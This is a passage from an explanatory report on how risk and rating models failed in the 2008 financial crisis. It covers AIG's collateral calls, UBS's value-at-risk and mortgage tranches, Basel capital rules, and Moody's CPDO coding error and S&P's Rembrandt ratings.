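| September 15 | 32.0 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| September 16 | 33.9 | 22.4 | 11.4 |

On Friday, September 12, AIG had about $9 billion in cash, and lenders were refusing to renew its short-term debt. On Monday, Lehman Brothers went bankrupt and all three rating agencies downgraded AIG. The downgrades account for most of the jump in the table. The French bank Société Générale, whose contracts had a larger allowance tied to AIG's rating, raised its demand by $5.5 billion. A group of banks that might have lent AIG the money gave up, and on Tuesday the Federal Reserve rescued the company.

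AIG also lost money by lending securities, and Gorton's model can't explain those losses. AIG's life insurance companies lent out their bonds in return for cash, and another subsidiary invested most of that cash in assets that depended on house prices or mortgages. When AIG's position weakened, the borrowers returned the bonds and asked for their money back, $5.2 billion of it on September 15 alone. This business lost about $21 billion in 2008, compared with $28.6 billion on the swaps. It had also increased its mortgage investments after 2005, just when AIG Financial Products was trying to stop adding to its own.

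### Whether the tranches defaulted

In 2010 Cassano still maintained that the model had been right about defaults. He thought there would have been "few, if any, realized losses" if AIG had been able to keep the swaps. On this view, AIG failed because it ran out of cash during a panic, and Gorton had used the model to correctly answer the question he was asked.

The evidence is against him. McDonald and Paulson followed the mortgage investments from both businesses until October 2014. Some had their principal written down, so investors will never get all their money back. The Commission describes a Goldman CDO called Abacus on which AIG had to pay for losses on the super-senior tranche itself. MBIA and Ambac didn't have to post collateral when prices fell, but they were also among the firms with the greatest losses on CDOs.

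A few failures don't by themselves refute a forecast of 99.85 percent. If that figure applied to each of the roughly 117 swaps, and the swaps failed independently, there would be about a 16 percent chance of at least one loss. Several losses would be very unlikely unless the tranches tended to fail together. The rating agencies' experience with mortgage CDOs suggests that they did. If more than half of the BBB bonds in a pool default, as happened to those issued from 2005 to 2007, a cushion of 30 percent may not be enough. AIG had insured many CDOs from before the worst years, but some of their managers could replace old assets with new ones, including the especially bad mortgages of 2006 and 2007. AIG's staff could complain about the replacements but couldn't stop them.

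The calculation was too optimistic about defaults, and AIG relied on it even though it did not estimate how much collateral the swaps might require. Because AIG expected almost no defaults, it sold the swaps very cheaply and didn't hedge them. The missing collateral estimate explains why it needed a rescue in September 2008, before anyone knew how many of the tranches would default. Even if every tranche had eventually paid in full, AIG would have had to find the $33.9 billion.

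### What the executives believed

In December 2007, when the demands were already in the billions, AIG's chief executive, Martin Sullivan, said the models gave the company "a very high level of comfort." Gorton seems to have seen the crisis mostly as a loss of confidence. In late 2008, when he and his Yale students discussed why investors had begun to doubt the value of everything, he said, "There doesn't seem to be a fundamental reason why" (the Journal, quoted in The Aleph Blog's *There doesn’t seem to be a fundamental reason why*).

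Forster also admitted that in July 2005 he had asked whether the model needed extra analysis for CDOs with many interest-only loans, borrowers with low credit scores or mortgages concentrated in a few regions. Over the following months he and others concluded that lenders were becoming careless, and the unit decided to stop insuring new subprime deals. It told the market in February 2006, though it still completed deals that were under way. It didn't hedge the swaps it had sold. Forster said that in hindsight it should have, but at the time hedging would have contradicted the credit analysis the whole business was based on.

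Cassano gave the same reason, that loans from earlier years were "not tainted" by the decline in standards. But subprime loans made in 2004 had already defaulted at more than twice the rate that Rajan and colleagues' model predicted. Although AIG's managers noticed the problem earlier than most, they were still a year or two late.

Their pay gave them a reason to sell swaps, because the bonus pool was a fixed share of the unit's new earnings. Cassano decided how to divide the pool, and in the later years he sometimes earned twice as much as AIG's chief executive. After he left, AIG paid him $1 million a month as a consultant until September 2008, according to Life Insurance International.

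But highly paid employees generally had to leave up to 45 percent of their pay in the unit's own debt for several years, and could lose it if the business failed. Cassano also says he volunteered to take no bonus for 2007. His account is self-serving, but the deferred pay fits the other evidence that these people believed the model. The traders who used the Gaussian copula, by contrast, mostly distrusted it and could often take their bonuses in the first year.

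### A warning in 2005 and a rescue in 2008

AIG used the software to choose the attachment point and to support the claim that a deal was safe. Its committee could reject any deal. When managers departed from the model, they did so to be more cautious, unlike the rating committees. Nobody at AIG wanted the result, so this is closer to an automation error than the inflated ratings are, even though people made the decisions and signed every contract.

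No coding error appears in the testimony or later studies. The modeling errors were relying on the agencies' ratings, assuming too mild a recession, and using an estimate of defaults to judge contracts that could also lose money when prices fell. AIG knew about the last error and had more than a year after Goldman's first demand to act on it. By then, though, correcting the model would not have helped much, because AIG could not cancel the swaps without paying for the losses, and hedging them had become expensive.

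AIG's shareholders lost most of their investment. The government took a stake of nearly 80 percent and put public money at risk, though it eventually recovered more than it had put in. The banks that had bought the swaps did much better. The New York Fed lent $24.3 billion to a new company, Maiden Lane III, which bought the CDOs from the banks. In exchange, the banks canceled the swaps (Engbith and Jeffereis 2020), which ended the demands for collateral.

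## Value-at-risk at UBS and in bank capital rules

AIG sold protection on the safest tranches of mortgage CDOs because its model estimated that they had almost no risk of default. UBS, the largest bank in Switzerland, made a similar bet by keeping such tranches. It held about $50 billion of them when the crisis began and lost more on them than on any other investment. Its managers tracked market risk mainly through value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio is expected to exceed on only a set percentage of days, and the tranches barely affected that figure. Regulators also used VaR to set how much capital banks had to hold against trading losses.

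### How banks calculate VaR

A bank with a 99 percent one-day VaR of $23 million expects to lose more than $23 million on one trading day in 100. The simplest way to calculate VaR assumes that gains and losses follow a normal distribution. Suppose a $1 billion portfolio has a daily volatility of 1 percent, so the standard deviation of its daily gain or loss is $10 million. A normal variable falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its average 1 percent of the time, so the VaR is 2.33 × $10 million, or about $23 million. If daily results are independent, the standard deviation over ten days is √10 times as large, and the ten-day VaR is about $74 million.

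In 1996 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors whose standards national regulators turn into law, let banks use their own VaR models to set their capital. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before lenders and depositors lose anything. A bank had to calculate a ten-day VaR at 99 percent from at least a year of data and average it over the last 60 days. It then had to multiply the average by at least three, as a margin for whatever the model had missed. In the example, that requires about $221 million of capital.

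Regulators increasingly trusted banks' own figures. Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson describe in *The Sub-prime Crisis* how, shortly before the crisis, the British regulator let the mortgage lender Northern Rock use its own estimates of credit risk, although this would sharply reduce its capital.

Many banks use historical simulation instead of assuming a normal distribution. A program takes today's positions, looks up how prices moved on each of the last 500 trading days, and calculates what the bank would gain or lose if each day's moves happened again. It sorts the 500 results, and roughly the fifth-worst is the 99 percent VaR. A large bank may hold millions of positions, many without a price history, so the program replaces each with a few "risk factors" that do have one, such as an interest rate or a stock index. This step, which risk managers call mapping, is easy to get wrong because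 somebody has to decide what a new product resembles.

Historical simulation also assumes that the coming days will resemble the recent past. Jorion (2009) points out in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* that the daily volatility of US stocks averaged 0.7 percent from 2004 to 2006, and that a model with a one-year window reacted too slowly when markets became more volatile in mid-2007. Suppose volatility jumps from 0.7 to 2 percent and stays there. After 20 trading days, a model that weights the last 250 days equally still estimates volatility at about 0.9 percent, and losses exceed its 99 percent VaR on about 15 percent of days. A common alternative gives yesterday a weight of 6 percent and each earlier day 6 percent less weight than the day after it. After the same 20 days, it estimates volatility at 1.7 percent.

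Neither method estimates the size of losses beyond the threshold. A trader might earn $10,000 a day for insuring a $500 million bond that has a 0.5 percent chance of defaulting on any given day. The trader loses nothing on 99.5 percent of days, so the 99 percent VaR is zero, even though the average loss is $2.5 million a day and the worst loss is $500 million. No real bond is that risky, but AIG's swaps had the same pattern of payoffs, as does any position that pays a small, steady income for covering rare, large losses. Jorion recommends also looking at the average of the losses beyond the threshold, which would reveal the risk in this example.

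### Counting the bad days

A bank can backtest its VaR by comparing each day's trading result with the VaR it calculated from the previous day's positions. A loss larger than the VaR counts as an "exception." In a year of 250 trading days, a good model should produce two or three exceptions at 99 percent, and about 13 at 95 percent, the level most US banks used. Under the 1996 rules, a bank with ten or more exceptions in a year normally had to multiply its VaR by four instead of three, which would raise the capital in the example from $221 million to $294 million.

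In the third quarter of 2007, UBS had 16 exceptions, or days when its trading loss exceeded its 99 percent value-at-risk, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net. They were the bank's first exceptions since 1998. Jorion collected the figures for five banks.

| Bank and VaR level | Expected in a year | 2006 | First half of 2007 | Third quarter of 2007 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
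|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 95% | 13 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Bear Stearns, 95% | 13 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| JPMorgan Chase, 99% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Credit Suisse, 99% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| UBS, 99% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 13 |

UBS's total of 29 was about ten times what a good model would produce, and Jorion concludes that the bank's system was flawed. He also notes that the banks differed widely and that the worst two in the table, Bear Stearns and UBS, suffered the most devastating losses. On that view, backtesting worked because it identified the banks with bad models.

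Lehman Brothers is a counterexample. It reported only three exceptions at 95 percent in the first three quarters of 2007, when nine or ten would have been normal, and went bankrupt a year later. *Exceptions to the rule*, another Risk.net article, concludes that exceptions can't predict which banks will fail. A bank can fail because lenders stop renewing its loans, and daily trading losses don't measure that risk.

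The years without exceptions were also suspicious. A correct 99 percent model would have given UBS about 20 exceptions between 1998 and mid-2007, and it had none. Bear Stearns had none in 2006, when it should have had about 13. The banks' VaR was therefore too high for ordinary days, perhaps partly because daily trading results include fees, which offset small losses. But regulators penalized banks only for having too many exceptions, so a long run without any looked like good risk management.

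The models' risk estimates rose later. *The risk of value-at-risk* (Campbell), a survey of large banks' figures for 2008, reports that exceptions (days when losses exceeded VaR) soared and that almost every kind of VaR rose massively at most banks. VaR rose fastest in the last quarter of the year, after Lehman had failed.

### How $50 billion of tranches showed almost no risk

UBS investigated its own losses and published a summary for its shareholders in April 2008. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, the bank's general counsel and internal auditors wrote it, with help from outside law firms and accountants. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, which regulated the bank, then ran its own inquiry, and its report *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirms the bank's account on all the important points.

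The desk that assembled CDOs kept the super-senior tranches that outsiders didn't want. UBS could borrow cheaply because of its AA+ rating, and it lent to its trading desks on the same favorable terms whatever they bought. A desk could therefore earn a margin on each tranche, but the margin was so small that the business was worthwhile only in large amounts. Salmon, in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, quotes the bank's admission that it had bought $20.8 billion of its $50 billion of super-senior tranches from others.

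The risk system needed a price history for these tranches, but hardly any existed. According to Jorion, UBS mapped them to the interest rates on ordinary company bonds rated AAA, which rarely move much. A super-senior tranche can collapse once losses reach it, whereas a company bond usually loses value gradually. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, Risk.net's summary of the shareholder report, notes that the VaR calculations and stress tests used data from five years of "relatively positive growth."

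The desk then bought protection, but often only against the first 2 to 4 percent of losses on a tranche. It chose this level from past price movements, which suggested that losses would never go further, so it "considered the position as fully hedged," in the words Salmon quotes. If a $1 billion tranche with 3 percent protection fell to 70 cents on the dollar, UBS would lose $300 million and recover $30 million. At the end of 2007, tranches with this limited protection accounted for about 63 percent of UBS's super-senior losses.

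Finally, senior managers saw only net figures, which left out positions the desk counted as hedged. The bank therefore treated these tranches as "VaR neutral," and they were missing from important risk reports. A VaR limit stops a trader from buying more shares because each purchase raises the VaR, but the desk could add another $10 billion of super-senior tranches without getting any closer to its limit. Most of the business lines had no separate ceiling on the size of their holdings. The capital rules helped little, because the tranches were in the trading book, where capital requirements depended on VaR, and their AAA ratings kept those requirements low.

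The Swiss Federal Banking Commission puts UBS's write-downs by mid-2008 at about $42.8 billion, of which $21.7 billion came from super-senior tranches. Most of the rest came from other mortgage investments, including those of Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house fund business. The desk that managed the bank's liquidity reserve had also invested in AAA bonds backed by mortgages and other consumer loans. FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes* values that portfolio at $25 billion to $30 billion. Its managers assumed that they could sell the bonds within a month at an acceptable price. When they needed to sell, they could not find buyers, and UBS wrote down the reserve by $1.99 billion.

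### Who at UBS could have stopped it

Several groups had a chance to act, and each had part of the information.

UBS's own mortgage researchers published reports in 2007 describing a deteriorating subprime market, and gave a telephone presentation to investors called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" They also questioned whether anyone could value subprime bonds with models when market indexes gave a different price. But they worked separately from the traders and didn't expect AAA bonds to suffer, so reading their reports would not have been enough to persuade a trader to sell super-senior tranches.

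While explaining the losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, which UBS closed in May 2007, the bank's internal auditors told a risk committee that the lower tranches of a CDO could erode suddenly. The committee asked for a detailed check of whether the investment bank had similar risks, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. The regulator found no other follow-up.

Risk managers considered more aggressive settings for their models, which might have anticipated what happened, but discarded them because they seemed unrealistic. This is the clearest evidence that the low risk figures reflected a human judgment, because the program would have calculated the effect of a severe fall in prices if someone had set it to.

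A cap on total size would have worked without anyone predicting a crash. Senior managers had discussed limits on the balance sheet since 2005, but in March 2007 a risk committee rejected hard limits for the time being, and UBS introduced them only in the middle of the year. UBS also approved the thinly hedged trades one at a time, often after it already owned the tranche. A review of the whole business might have led to a ceiling, but staff were still preparing that review in mid-2007 and abandoned it when the market collapsed. In late May 2007, managers of the bond business were planning for growth and expected to need much higher VaR limits.

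The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for the sake of their bonuses, or that risk controllers had deliberately looked away. It thought they believed that UBS had enough protection. The purchases in the second quarter of 2007 fit that view, since people who expected a collapse would have had little reason to buy more. But the regulator admitted that supervisors had missed the danger, so it had some reason to favor an explanation in which nobody could have known. Pay still mattered, because bonuses depended on gross revenue, with "no formal account taken of the quality or sustainability of those earnings," according to the shareholder report quoted by Swissinfo.

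### Calm markets and forced sales

UBS's mistakes were specific to that bank, but VaR can also cause trouble when every bank calculates it correctly. In 2001 the economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin and several co-authors warned the Basel Committee about this in *An Academic Response to Basel II*. VaR treats price movements as if banks' own trades did not affect them. In a crisis, prices move largely because banks are selling, and a bank that sells because its VaR has risen raises other banks' VaR too.

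If a bank lets its traders run a one-day VaR of up to $23 million, as in the first example, the largest portfolio they can hold is $23 million divided by the product of 2.33 and the daily volatility.

1. Markets are calm and volatility falls from 1 to 0.7 percent. The traders can now hold about $1.4 billion instead of $1 billion, and they borrow money to do so. Other banks do the same, which pushes prices up and makes markets look even calmer.
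2. Something goes wrong, and volatility rises to 2 percent. The limit now allows only $500 million.
3. The traders have to sell $900 million of assets, almost two-thirds of the portfolio. Banks with the same limits are selling at the same time.
4. The sales push prices down and volatility up, which lowers the limit again. Losses also shrink the banks' capital, so managers may reduce the VaR they allow.

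Danielsson and Shin compared this to London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway when it opened in 2000. Pedestrians all adjusted their steps at the same moment to keep their balance, which made the bridge sway more.

Jorion thinks many institutions entered 2007 with high leverage because volatility had been so low, which is part of the first step. In *UBS expects subprime losses of $680 million in third quarter*, UBS's chief executive, Marcel Rohner, gave a similar reason for the bank's losses, saying that it had much larger positions than its rivals in a market that "has for many years had low volatility." Tobias Adrian and Shin later found that large investment banks tended to borrow more when VaR per dollar of assets fell, as the loop predicts.

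It is harder to show that VaR caused the selling. Banks also sold because lenders demanded more collateral or stopped lending, which would have forced them to sell even without VaR. The 60-day average in the capital rule slows the reaction to a shock, though it also gives a bank longer to keep buying in calm markets. The loop doesn't explain UBS's super-senior tranches very well. Their VaR was close to zero in any market, so no limit forced UBS to sell them, and when it wanted to sell, it couldn't. The loop probably did more damage in markets where bonds still had buyers.

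### Taleb's objection and Jorion's reply

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who later wrote *The Black Swan*, attacked VaR in a 1997 debate with Jorion, a finance professor who had just written a textbook on it. Taleb argued that nobody can estimate the risk of rare events from a short record. A year of data contains only two or three days beyond the 99 percent threshold, and the worst losses, which decide whether a bank survives, may not be in the data. He also thought a false number was worse than none, because people take more risk when they believe they have measured it. He compared VaR to a faulty altimeter and said a pilot with no altimeter would at least look out of the window.

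Jorion replied that an approximate measure is better than none, and that VaR was never meant to measure the worst-case loss. In 2009 he still defended VaR but conceded a good deal. He criticized Deutsche Bank for reporting that it needed 13,611 million euros of capital to survive a year with 99.98 percent confidence, which means the capital would fall short in one year out of 5,000. Jorion thought the figure was uncertain by several billion euros. He also said risk management "should be driven by people, not machines."

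In 2009 he mainly argued that a large loss doesn't prove that a risk model is bad. A portfolio that moves half as much as the US stock market should have lost about 19 percent in 2008, when the market lost 38 percent. A good model would have included such a year, because the market had lost 43 percent in 1931. Any manager who found the loss intolerable should have owned fewer shares. He used Goldman Sachs to show that VaR can help. In December 2006 its mortgage desk lost more than its VaR on several days in a row. The bank did a detailed analysis and then cut its exposure.

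Jorion and Taleb disagree largely about how people react to the value-at-risk number. Goldman Sachs's managers treated a few surprising losses as a reason to investigate, as Jorion recommends, while UBS's managers treated years without exceptions as a reason to trust the number, as Taleb feared. But Goldman's mortgage desk had losses to notice. UBS's super-senior tranches showed hardly any until the losses were very large, so backtesting could not have revealed the problem early enough.

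Neither side's general argument quite fits what went wrong at UBS. Taleb's point about rare events is strong when no past data resemble the disaster, but Jorion cites research by Gunter Löffler, who found that standard models of US house prices would have produced a range of forecasts that included the actual fall. The risk was therefore partly measurable. UBS's system treated the tranches as company bonds and never connected them to house prices, so better statistics about company bonds would not have helped UBS measure it.

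### What the rules use now

The Basel Committee's first change, agreed in 2009, required banks to also calculate a stressed VaR, which applies the price movements of a bad year, such as 2008, to their current positions. If volatility in the bad year was 2.5 percent, the stressed ten-day VaR in the example is about $184 million. With the same multiplier of three, total capital rises from $221 million to about $770 million. The stressed figure also weakens the feedback loop, because the stress period stays the same when markets are calm.

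In 2016 the committee decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5 percent of days. For a portfolio with normally distributed profits and losses, expected shortfall is almost the same as a 99 percent VaR, about $23 million in the example. For the trader insuring the $500 million bond, it is about $100 million, while VaR is zero. The new standard, revised in 2019, also assumes that a bank will need up to 120 days to get rid of assets that are hard to sell.

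Stressed VaR and expected shortfall might not have helped UBS, because both would still have been small for AAA company bonds. Another change in the 2016 standard would have made a larger difference. Banks must now use a formula from the regulators, instead of their own models, to set the capital for securitizations such as CDO tranches. The capital therefore no longer depends on whether a bank has mapped a CDO correctly, but the regulators' formula has to be right.

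Countries have been slow to adopt the new standard. Canada and Japan adopted it in 2024, and Switzerland in January 2025. The European Commission postponed the start to January 2027, and British regulators proposed giving banks that use their own models until 2028. American regulators published a draft in July 2023, which banks fiercely opposed. In 2026, large banks in the United States and the European Union therefore still calculate capital from VaR and stressed VaR.

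Backtesting also still uses VaR under the new standard, and the old complaints continue. FX Markets' *Fortunes of VAR* describes how the war in Ukraine caused exceptions at European banks and how risk managers resented the extra capital. *UBS logs three VAR breaches on legacy Credit Suisse positions* reports that after UBS took over Credit Suisse in 2023, inherited positions produced three exceptions in one quarter, two short of the number that raises the multiplier.

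### A limit that could not stop anyone

At UBS, VaR influenced how much traders could hold and how much capital the bank needed. Managers had several opportunities to overrule it by capping the size of the positions. They trusted the model, whereas the rating committees departed from theirs to please clients. Because that trust led to a result the managers didn't want, this is one of the stronger cases for an automation error. The main weakness in the case is that people had chosen the mild assumptions and rejected harsher ones.

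The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no coding error that explains the losses. UBS knew that its computer systems were struggling with the volume of trades and the new products, but the Commission doesn't consider this the cause. The model errors were treating CDO tranches as company bonds, relying on data from calm years, counting a hedge against the first few percent of losses as a complete hedge, and assuming that UBS could sell quickly.

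UBS's shareholders bore the losses first, but the Swiss government and central bank also took on risk that the bank's own capital should have covered. UBS lost 20.9 billion francs in 2008, according to FX Markets' *UBS admits Sfr20.9bn loss*, and planned to cut 5,500 jobs by mid-2009. In October 2008 the government put 6 billion francs into UBS, and the central bank agreed to take over up to $60 billion of its hard-to-sell assets. Both later made a profit.

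Nobody corrected the model in time to prevent this. The exceptions in August 2007 showed within days that something was wrong, but by then UBS could not sell the tranches. *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* reports that in early 2008 UBS stopped including its US mortgage positions in its daily VaR, calling VaR "neither an adequate measure of the risks in such illiquid positions" nor a suitable way to control them. UBS announced in 2010 that it had replaced almost its entire management team and that its board would not sue the former managers.

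## The coding error in Moody's ratings of CPDOs

The sixth model, which Moody's used to rate constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs), contained a coding error that made the notes look safer than Moody's own method implied. Moody's staff found the error in January 2007, but the public learned of it only in May 2008. Nobody has traced the losses from the other five models to a coding error.

The Dutch bank ABN Amro invented the CPDO in 2006. CPDO notes paid 2 percentage points a year more than the rate at which banks lend to each other, and S&P rated the first ones AAA. AAA bonds backed by good European mortgages typically paid less than 0.2 points above that rate, according to a Financial Times feature reposted on the blog Don the Libertarian Democrat (2009).

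### How a CPDO raised its bets after losses

A CPDO sold credit default swaps, as AIG did, but on company debt. Gordy and Willemann (2010), in *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations*, describe the mechanism. For every $100 from investors, it went roughly like this:

1. The fund keeps the $100 in cash and sells protection on two standard lists of companies, one North American and one European. It can insure up to $1,500 of debt.
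2. Each day the manager compares the fund's value with the value of everything it still has to pay. The difference is the shortfall, and a larger shortfall means that the fund should sell more protection.
3. Every six months the fund switches to updated lists, which leave out companies that have lost their investment-grade rating.
4. If the shortfall reaches zero, the fund closes its swaps and pays investors from its cash. If the fund's value falls to about $10, it closes the swaps and returns what is left, which counts as a default.

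A typical formula for the amount of protection, as a multiple of the investors' money, is

multiplier × shortfall / (premium × years remaining).

Suppose the shortfall is $21, the premium is 0.35 percent a year and ten years remain. Insuring $100 of debt would earn $3.50 over that time, so the fund would need to insure $600 to close the gap. The formula multiplies this by 2.5, which brings the amount insured to the $1,500 limit. If the market premium then rises to 0.45 percent, the fund loses about $7 because it sold about five years of protection at the lower premium. The shortfall grows to $28, and the formula keeps the fund at the limit even though it has less money to cover losses.

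The idea depended on premiums returning to their average after a rise, as they usually had. An older product with a similar name, constant proportion portfolio insurance, does the reverse and cuts exposure after a loss. ABN Amro itself compared the CPDO to doubling your bet after a loss, which usually lets you "bet yourself out of the hole."

Gordy and Willemann calculated what would have happened to a close copy of the first CPDO.

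| Date | Premium on the North American list | Value of the fund per $100 invested |
|---|---|---|
| August 2006 | about 0.35% | $99 |
| Mid-March 2008 | 1.93% | $14 |
| Early May 2008 | 0.86% | $83 |
| November 20, 2008 | 2.79% | $10, so the fund closes |

The recovery in the spring of 2008 shows why the bet could look reasonable. But premiums rose again, and the fund had almost no money left to wait for them to fall.

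### The bug and the committee

Moody's had no program that could rate CPDOs, so it wrote one in the summer of 2006. By the end of the year it had rated notes from twelve CPDOs, all sold in Europe. The best account of what happened next is the SEC's Report of Investigation (2010).

In January 2007, a Moody's analyst in New York who was helping with an American bank's CPDO investigated why the bank's model and Moody's gave different results. The analyst found a coding error in Moody's program that had raised the model's results for eleven of the twelve CPDOs by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, or steps on the rating scale. Without the error, notes rated Aaa would have come out between Aa1 and A1, which are still good ratings. The SEC did not publish what the faulty code calculated.

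Rating committee members in France and Britain discussed what to do. On January 24 one of them wrote to the chair that Moody's reputation was at stake, and that accepting milder assumptions would be better than allowing even "a hint that the model has a bug." Moody's corrected the code on February 12 but left the existing ratings alone. On April 27 the committee voted not to downgrade the notes. The notes were performing well, so Moody's could not have justified a downgrade without announcing the error. The committee also worried about bad press, about investors who had relied on the ratings, and about vindicating a competitor that had criticized Moody's CPDO ratings. Moody's rules forbade the committee to consider any of this.

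The committee began to downgrade the notes in January 2008, blaming market conditions and not mentioning the error. The Financial Times obtained internal documents and first reported the error on May 20. It wrote that the error had affected ratings by up to four notches and that senior staff had known about it since early 2007 (the report is reproduced in AdvisorAnalyst's *Moody's 'AAA' Mistake*). Siew's *Moody's stock suffers record plunge on rating error* reports that Moody's shares fell more than 13 percent the next day, their largest one-day drop since the company became independent in 2000. On July 1 Moody's admitted that committee members had considered inappropriate factors, and it later dismissed three senior managers.

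The newspaper also reported that when Moody's fixed the code, it made two changes to its method that let CPDOs keep their Aaa ratings. According to Salmon's *A New Moody's Rating Scandal*, an internal document showed that Moody's had dropped a third change because it "did not help the rating." Salmon calls this a smoking gun. The SEC made no finding about the changes, so the evidence for them, though damaging, comes from a leak.

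Fortune's *SEC drops Moody's fraud case* (2010) recounts that the SEC's staff had recommended a civil case against Moody's. The SEC decided against a fraud case because the committee had met in Europe and the notes had been on sale there, which made it unclear whether American law applied. Instead, it issued a warning to all rating agencies and noted that Congress had since extended the law to cover such cases.

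In September 2008 Moody's admitted to a second coding error, this time in the model it used to monitor CPDOs, and put €854 million of them under review, according to *End of the line for CPDOs*, an article on Risk.net.

### What the corrected program would have predicted

Fixing the code would have lowered the ratings, but it would not have warned anyone of the coming defaults. The first CPDO to default, which UBS had arranged, sold protection only on financial companies. Moody's rated it Aaa in March 2007, a month after correcting the code, and it defaulted that November. The rating implied less than a 1 in 250,000 chance of default within a year.

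Gordy and Willemann rebuilt the parts of both agencies' models that forecast premiums. They started S&P's model at the actual premium in March 2007, 0.316 percent, and simulated the following year 10 million times. The simulated premium never went above 1.02 percent, but the actual premium had reached 1.445 percent by February 2008. They then ran Moody's model 20 million times, and in no run did the premiums for three grades of company all reach their November 20, 2007 levels within eight months. The result was the same when they undid the changes that the newspaper had described, as far as they could guess them.

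One reason was that Moody's assumed another low correlation, this one of 0.08 between changes in the premiums for A and Baa companies. Gordy and Willemann measured 0.39 for 2001 to 2003 and 0.66 for the years just before the crisis.

They conclude that the bug "did not play a fundamental role" in the failure of the ratings. If the models had given the premiums of early 2008 a realistic chance, CPDOs could not have had an investment-grade rating at all. The highest grade below investment grade is ten notches under Aaa, while the bug added at most four. The severity of the crisis doesn't fully excuse the assumptions, because the models also gave the premiums of late 2007 almost no chance, although premiums had been about as high in 2002. The rating agency Fitch had also argued in April 2007 that the first CPDOs didn't even deserve AA.

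### S&P and the Rembrandt notes

S&P used its own program, which Moody's coding error did not affect. In June 2008, S&P reported one error in a trial version of a CPDO model but said that correcting it changed no ratings. S&P's serious mistakes were in the inputs, and they were revealed in an Australian court case about CPDOs called the Rembrandt notes.

*Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (Jagot, 2012) describes how S&P adapted its model from one of ABN Amro's. For an AAA rating, the CPDO had to default in fewer than 0.728 percent of the simulations. One of the inputs was the volatility of the premiums. ABN Amro told S&P in writing five times that this had averaged 15 percent, when the true figure was about 28 percent. S&P could easily have checked, but didn't. It had earlier used 35 percent for another product based on the same lists of companies.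 The judge could not establish how ABN Amro had arrived at 15 percent.

S&P also assumed that premiums would tend toward a low average for one year and a higher one for the next nine. If the low period had lasted two years, the notes would have failed the AAA test. In the model, higher premiums helped the CPDO by raising its income, without also raising defaults. At least one person at S&P thought ABN Amro had "gamed" the model, whether or not on purpose.

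By October 2006 S&P knew that 15 percent was too low and had decided to use 25 percent. On October 31 it still gave AAA to the Rembrandt notes, which local councils would soon buy. It did not run the model on them because it treated them as a copy of an earlier deal. The notes would have failed the AAA test at 25 percent. A senior analyst wrote of the CPDO ratings that "they had nothing to do with the model!" Even 25 percent would have been a poor guide to the risk, judging by Gordy and Willemann's simulations of S&P's model, which used that figure.

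Local Government Financial Services, an Australian firm that invested money for councils in New South Wales, bought A$45 million of the notes and sold about A$16 million of them to 13 councils. When the notes closed in October 2008, the councils got back less than 10 percent of their money. The firm lost almost A$16 million on notes it had kept. Jagot found that S&P had been negligent and misled investors, and that ABN Amro and Local Government Financial Services were also at fault. She divided the councils' damages equally among the three.

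In 2014 three appeal judges unanimously upheld the findings against S&P, which by then accepted that its rating had been flawed, as Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) explains. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Appendix 7*, the original decision is believed to be the first judgment against a rating agency for negligence and misleading conduct.

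### How much the size of the market explains

The coding error did far less damage than the mistakes in the ratings of mortgage CDOs. This doesn't show that software faults stay small, because the CPDO market was tiny. Gordy and Willemann cite estimates for March 2007 that range from under $2 billion to about 5.2 billion (at most $7 billion if the larger figure is in euros). *The carpenter and his tools* (Buttonwood Views, 2008) quotes a Bloomberg report that investors lost up to 90 percent when banks closed the funds.

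The table uses these figures to estimate the most that investors could have lost, and compares that amount with the International Monetary Fund's estimate for mortgage CDOs.

| | Amount sold | Loss | Loss per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPDO notes affected by Moody's first coding error | just under $1 billion | at most $0.9 billion | up to 90% |
| All CPDOs | $2–7 billion | at most about $6 billion | up to 90% |
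| Mortgage and similar CDOs that Moody's rated, 2000–2007 | $736 billion | about $290 billion | roughly 40% |

The last row is approximate because the Fund's estimate also covers CDOs that Moody's didn't rate. The first row uses the SEC's figure instead of the $4 billion given in *S&P may cut Moody's ratings*, another Risk.net article, because the SEC had investigated the ratings and is more likely to be right.

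Mortgage CDOs lost more than 300 times as much as the notes affected by the bug, but investors put over 700 times as much money into them, so the size of the market can explain the whole difference in losses. Per dollar, CPDOs may well have been the worse investment. CPDOs could probably not have grown as large as mortgage CDOs, because their regular switches to new lists would have moved prices against them, as Gordy and Willemann point out. That limit did not depend on anyone noticing the bug.

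The bug caused less than $0.9 billion of the loss, perhaps much less. Some buyers could hold only Aaa notes and would not have bought these if the rating had been correct. Others would have bought the notes at Aa2 and lost just as much. CPDOs that Moody's rated with the corrected code also failed.

Apart from size, the two kinds of error differ in how easily they can be found by comparing companies' results. A bug in one company's program makes its results differ from everyone else's, which is how the analyst found this one within months. ABN Amro and S&P used versions of the same model with much the same inputs, so comparing their results would have revealed very little. The low correlations that the agencies assumed for mortgage bonds were similarly hard to catch this way.

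But it may have been luck that the bug was in a program with so few users. Moody's CPDO model simulated defaults and downgrades with a version of CDOROM, the program behind its CDO ratings. An error in the code they shared could have affected hundreds of billions of dollars of bonds. In May 2008 Moody's said its review of the code did not cover subprime debt or CDOs, and outsiders could not check the programs because the agencies didn't publish enough detail. The lack of any known coding error in the mortgage models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that they had none.

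### The error before and after January 2007

Moody's program calculated the risk of each CPDO, and a committee used the result to set the rating. The error was unintentional, and nobody on the committee knew the result was wrong until January 2007. Up to then, this is the clearest automation error of the six cases. After that, people who knew the correct result chose to leave the ratings too high.

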